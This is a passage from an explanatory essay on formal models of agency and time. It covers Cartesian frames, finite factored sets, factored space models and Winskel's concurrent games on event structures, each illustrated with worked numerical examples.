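If rain has probability 0.2, cloud 0.3 and sun 0.5, the seaside road has an expected utility of 5.2 and the highway 5. Ordinary decision theory can therefore be applied to a frame whose entries are utilities, but the probabilities have to come from outside the frame.

What the agent can observe follows from the set of acts, so it isn't part of the definition either. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its policies, it also has a policy that gives the same results as the first when the fact holds and the same results as the second when it doesn't.

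*Time in Cartesian Frames* tests this on two players, Yosef and Zoe, who write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Zoe has four policies: choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit, or negate it, which means choosing the opposite digit. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four rules for the third, which makes eight policies. Seen from Yosef's side, the frame is:

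| Yosef's first digit | Yosef's third digit | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0 | 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0 | copy second | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0 | negate second | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1 | copy second | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1 | negate second | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

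Yosef sees Zoe's digit before he writes the third one, but by the definition he cannot observe it. Combining a policy that starts with 0 and one that starts with 1 would require a policy that starts with 0 if Zoe chooses 0 and with 1 if she chooses 1. No row does that, because Yosef moves first.

To express this, the modeller moves Yosef's first choice into the environment. The environment now has four states, one for each pair of first and second digits. Yosef chooses a third digit for each pair, which gives him 2⁴ = 16 policies, and in this frame he can observe Zoe's digit.

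Yosef has lost a choice but gained policies because the first table merges policies that never differ in their results. A full plan for Yosef consists of a first digit and one of the 16 rules for the third, so there are 32 plans. If he starts with 0, for example, the part of his rule for numbers that start with 1 has no effect. The 32 plans therefore take up only eight rows, each standing for four plans.

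Time enters as a sequence of partitions, or ways of dividing the eight possible numbers into groups. Two numbers are in the same group if they agree on everything chosen so far:

- Before any choice, all eight numbers form one group.
- After Yosef's first choice, there are two groups of four.
- After Zoe's choice, there are four groups of two.
- After Yosef's second choice, each number is on its own.

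The post proves that as the partition becomes finer, the agent controls less and observes more. An agent controls a fact if it can make sure the fact holds and can also make sure it doesn't. At the start, Yosef controls the first digit but can't observe it. Once he has chosen it and the choice counts as part of the environment, he can observe the digit but no longer controls it.

The modeller must supply the partitions, so a frame does not produce time by itself. The partitions don't have to form a single sequence. For example, numbers can be grouped by their first digit or by their second, which gives two partitions, neither finer than the other. Two parts of a system could each follow their own sequence, much as two processes can advance separately through the lattice of consistent cuts. The post works out only the case of one nested sequence, and it lists preferences and a fuller account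 of time among the work still to do.

### Coarse facts that come before detailed ones

Garrabrant's essay *Saving Time*, on MIRI's website, gives a reason to look for a different account of order. An agent models the consequences of its actions and acts because of them, so the consequences come after the action in one sense and before it in another, which makes a loop. Garrabrant hopes to remove the loop by distinguishing levels of detail. For example, someone who expects rain thinks "I'll stay dry" and takes an umbrella. The coarse fact that they stay dry comes before the action, and the details, such as where each raindrop lands, come after it.

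Causal graphs represent this badly. Where the drops land determines whether someone is dry, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed fact to the coarse one, the opposite of the direction needed in the example. The modeller can instead draw a path from the coarse fact to the detailed one, but can then also add a second copy of the coarse fact, computed from the detailed one. The two copies always have the same value, and Garrabrant asks what would stop us from swapping them.

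Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, turned part of this complaint into a proof. Leon Lang, who had criticised Wentworth's use of causal models, is one of the paper's authors. Suppose several thermometers feed an average, and a display shows the average with some random error. Two facts hold:

1. Once we know the average, the separate thermometers tell us nothing more about the display.
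2. Once we know the separate thermometers, the average tells us nothing more about the display.

The standard rule for reading independence off a DAG is d-separation. Any graph in which d-separation gives both of these facts also falsely implies that the display is independent of the thermometers and the average together. So no graph of the three variables shows exactly the independences that hold. The obvious graph, thermometers → average → display, misses the second fact.

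Wentworth's proposal has the same problem, because the interesting facts about an agent are often coarse. For example, a company's total spending is a function of thousands of separate purchases. If a modeller adds the total to the graph that contains the purchases, d-separation no longer identifies every independence correctly. Other researchers avoid this by keeping a separate causal model for each level of detail and defining maps between them.

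### Order from what a variable depends on

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) offers an alternative that starts with a set of possible worlds and no arrows. It represents this set as a product of factors, which work like coordinates in that each combination of their values picks out exactly one world. The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. X is **before** Y if Y's history contains all of X's, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains other factors.

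The exclusive-or of two independent bits, A and B, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If A and B are the factors, A's history is {A}, B's is {B}, and the exclusive-or's is {A, B}. Each bit is strictly before the exclusive-or, and neither bit is before the other. This partial order follows from the histories and doesn't have to be specified separately.

The same four worlds have other factorisations. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so A and the exclusive-or could serve as the factors, and then B would come last. Data can distinguish between the factorisations because factors must be independent. Suppose A is 1 with probability 0.8 and B is independently 1 with probability 0.7. The exclusive-or is then 1 in 30% of cases when A is 1 and in 70% when A is 0, so A and the exclusive-or can't both be factors.

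A short argument shows that if A and B share no factors and neither is constant, A is strictly before the exclusive-or in every factored set that fits, including those with factors nobody has observed:

1. A can be computed from B and the exclusive-or, so every factor in A's history is in one of theirs.
2. A and B share no factors, so A's whole history lies in the exclusive-or's.
3. By the same reasoning, so does B's.
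4. B is not constant, so it has at least one factor, which A lacks. The exclusive-or's history is therefore larger than A's.

Applying this to data requires inferring from independence that two variables share no factors. Garrabrant proves that two variables share no factors exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. If they are independent only for particular probabilities, the independence is a coincidence and the inference is wrong. For example, two fair bits and their XOR are pairwise independent, but no factored set gives all three pairs separate histories. Garrabrant calls this case a major obstacle to one planned use, finding causal order among logical statements.

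A slight bias removes the coincidence. If A is 0 with probability 51% and B is fair, the exclusive-or is 0 in 51% of cases when B is 0 and in 49% when B is 1. (Garrabrant and Wache's paper says that the biased bit is the one that stops being independent of the exclusive-or, but it is the other one.)

Every DAG has a corresponding factored space. For a graph A → B with binary variables, the space has three factors: A's value, the value B takes if A is 0, and the value B takes if A is 1. A's history contains only the first factor, and B's contains all three. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in general, one node is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the factored space. A modeller can therefore convert Wentworth's DAG to a factored space without losing its order, and can add averages, totals and other coarse variables.

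This order is still not the one a programmer needs, because it tracks where information comes from, and a deterministic program can take many steps without adding information. An exact copy of a file has the same history as the original, so each counts as before the other. In the cache example, process 1 writes "bar" to the database and then "bar" to the cache in every run. Because what it writes never varies, both histories are empty, and the model doesn't show which write came first. It can show this only if it includes something that varies with each step, such as a random delay.

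Factored sets give an exact definition of observation. One variable represents the agent's choice, and another represents everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event if its choice shares no factor with whether the event occurs and makes no difference to anything it cares about when the event does not occur. Suppose a guard is deciding what to do if they smell smoke. The decision doesn't affect whether there is smoke, and has no effect if there is none, so the guard can decide as if there were smoke. Wentworth's derivation of the rule for distributed decisions relied on the same assumption.

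It fails in the puzzles he set aside. In one called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's decision about what to do on tails therefore changes what happens on heads. An agent that sees tails has not observed the result, by Garrabrant's definition.

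The account of action is weaker. Working out what would happen if the exclusive-or were different requires knowing which bit to flip, and the exclusive-or doesn't determine that. The account represents what the agent wants only as an unranked list of the differences it cares about, so a utility function has to be added.

The theory also covers only finite sets, and continuous time would need infinitely many factors. In an infinite series of coin tosses, no single toss affects whether the number of heads is finite, so no toss belongs to every set of tosses that determines the answer. The intersection of those sets is empty, although the answer is not fixed in advance. Garrabrant compares three ways to repair the definitions but doesn't choose one. He still thinks factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, which he thinks Cartesian frames mostly fail to do.

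### Games with partially ordered moves

Computer scientists have worked on languages for concurrent events since the 1960s. In the actor model, each actor responds to a message by sending messages, creating new actors and setting how it will handle its next message, and the actors share no common timestep. In a Petri net, places hold tokens, and an event takes tokens from some places and puts them in others. Two events can happen independently if they need different tokens, but if both need the same single token, only one can take it.

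Event structures, which represented the two trains on a single track, are closely related to Petri nets. Winskel's *Events, Causality and Symmetry* describes how to unfold a net with loops into an event structure, where each repetition of an event becomes a separate event with its own causes.

These languages describe what can happen, and in their basic form they include neither probabilities nor goals. Describing a decision-maker may therefore require combining concurrency with decision theory under uncertainty. *Distributed Games and Strategies* (Winskel, 2016) shows that much of this work already exists.

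In this theory, a game is an event structure in which each event is a move by Player or Opponent. Winskel notes that Player can stand for a process and Opponent for its environment. *Bi-invariance for Uniform Strategies on Event Structures* (2022) explains that people call these games concurrent because a player can make several moves at once. A configuration is a set of moves that contains all the causes of its members and no conflicts. Like a consistent cut, it serves as both a state and a history.

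A strategy may make Player's moves wait for Opponent's moves. It may not make Opponent wait for anything beyond what the game's own order requires, and it must accept every move that Opponent is able to make. For example, if each side has one move and the game doesn't order them, a strategy can make Player wait for Opponent but not the reverse. These rules distinguish the agent from its environment without a clock.

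Player observes whatever its moves can depend on. The modeller limits what Player observes by giving each move a level and letting it depend only on moves at the same level or lower. The levels can be points in spacetime, with one point below another if an influence could travel from the first to the second.

Each configuration x has a probability v(x) that a play includes at least the moves in x. Suppose Player has two unordered moves, a and b, with v({a}) = 0.6, v({b}) = 0.5 and v({a, b}) = 0.4. The probability that neither happens is 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3. If v({a, b}) were 0.05, that probability would be −0.05, so Winskel's definition excludes such values because a probability can't be negative.

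Goals come in as a payoff for each configuration. Suppose Player and Opponent have one unordered move each, which they make with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Player gets 10 if both move, loses 2 if only Player moves, and otherwise gets nothing. Player's expected payoff is

0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.4.

This is an ordinary expected utility, and the calculation never mentions which move came first.

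Of these proposals, Winskel's games come closest to fully describing an agent, since they cover observation, action and payoff. Like Wentworth's DAG, they take causal order as given, and the modeller also has to specify at the outset which moves belong to the agent. Opponent's probabilities come from a strategy for Opponent, which, as Winskel notes, replaces the scheduler used in earlier work. The modeller therefore still has to supply the probabilities that an interleaving left undecided.

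The probabilistic theory also excludes races between Player and Opponent, which are positions where either could move but not both. If process 1 is Player and process 2 is Opponent, "process 1 reaches the database first" and "process 2 reaches the database first" form such a race. The modeller can avoid it by having the database set the order and counting it as part of Opponent.

Payoffs are zero-sum, so Player gains what Opponent loses. This suits worst-case planning but not teams. The restriction doesn't matter for an agent that faces a known random environment, because the agent only has to find the best reply to one fixed strategy. For the adversarial case, Winskel conjectured but did not prove that a large class of games with probabilistic strategies have a definite value. *Concurrent Strategies on Games with Algebras* (2024) extends the games by giving players algebraic operations to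 use in their strategies, and lists imperfect information and optimal strategies as goals for its second phase.

In the event structures that Winskel uses, each event has one fixed set of causes, which leaves a gap that affects very simple machines. Suppose two smoke detectors in different rooms are wired to one bell. Opponent can start a fire in either room or both. Player gets 1 if the bell rings when there is a fire and stays silent when there isn't, and −1 otherwise. The wiring always earns 1. But in the event structure, "the bell rings because of detector 1" and "the bell rings because of detector 2" have to be separate events that exclude each other. If both rooms burn, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Each probability must also stay the same when only one room burns, because a strategy can't depend on a fire that its move doesn't wait for. The best Player can do is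 give each event probability 1/2. If Opponent then starts a fire in one room chosen at random, the bell rings half the time and Player's expected payoff is 0. In 2016 Winskel was working on two extensions that would allow an event to have several independent causes.
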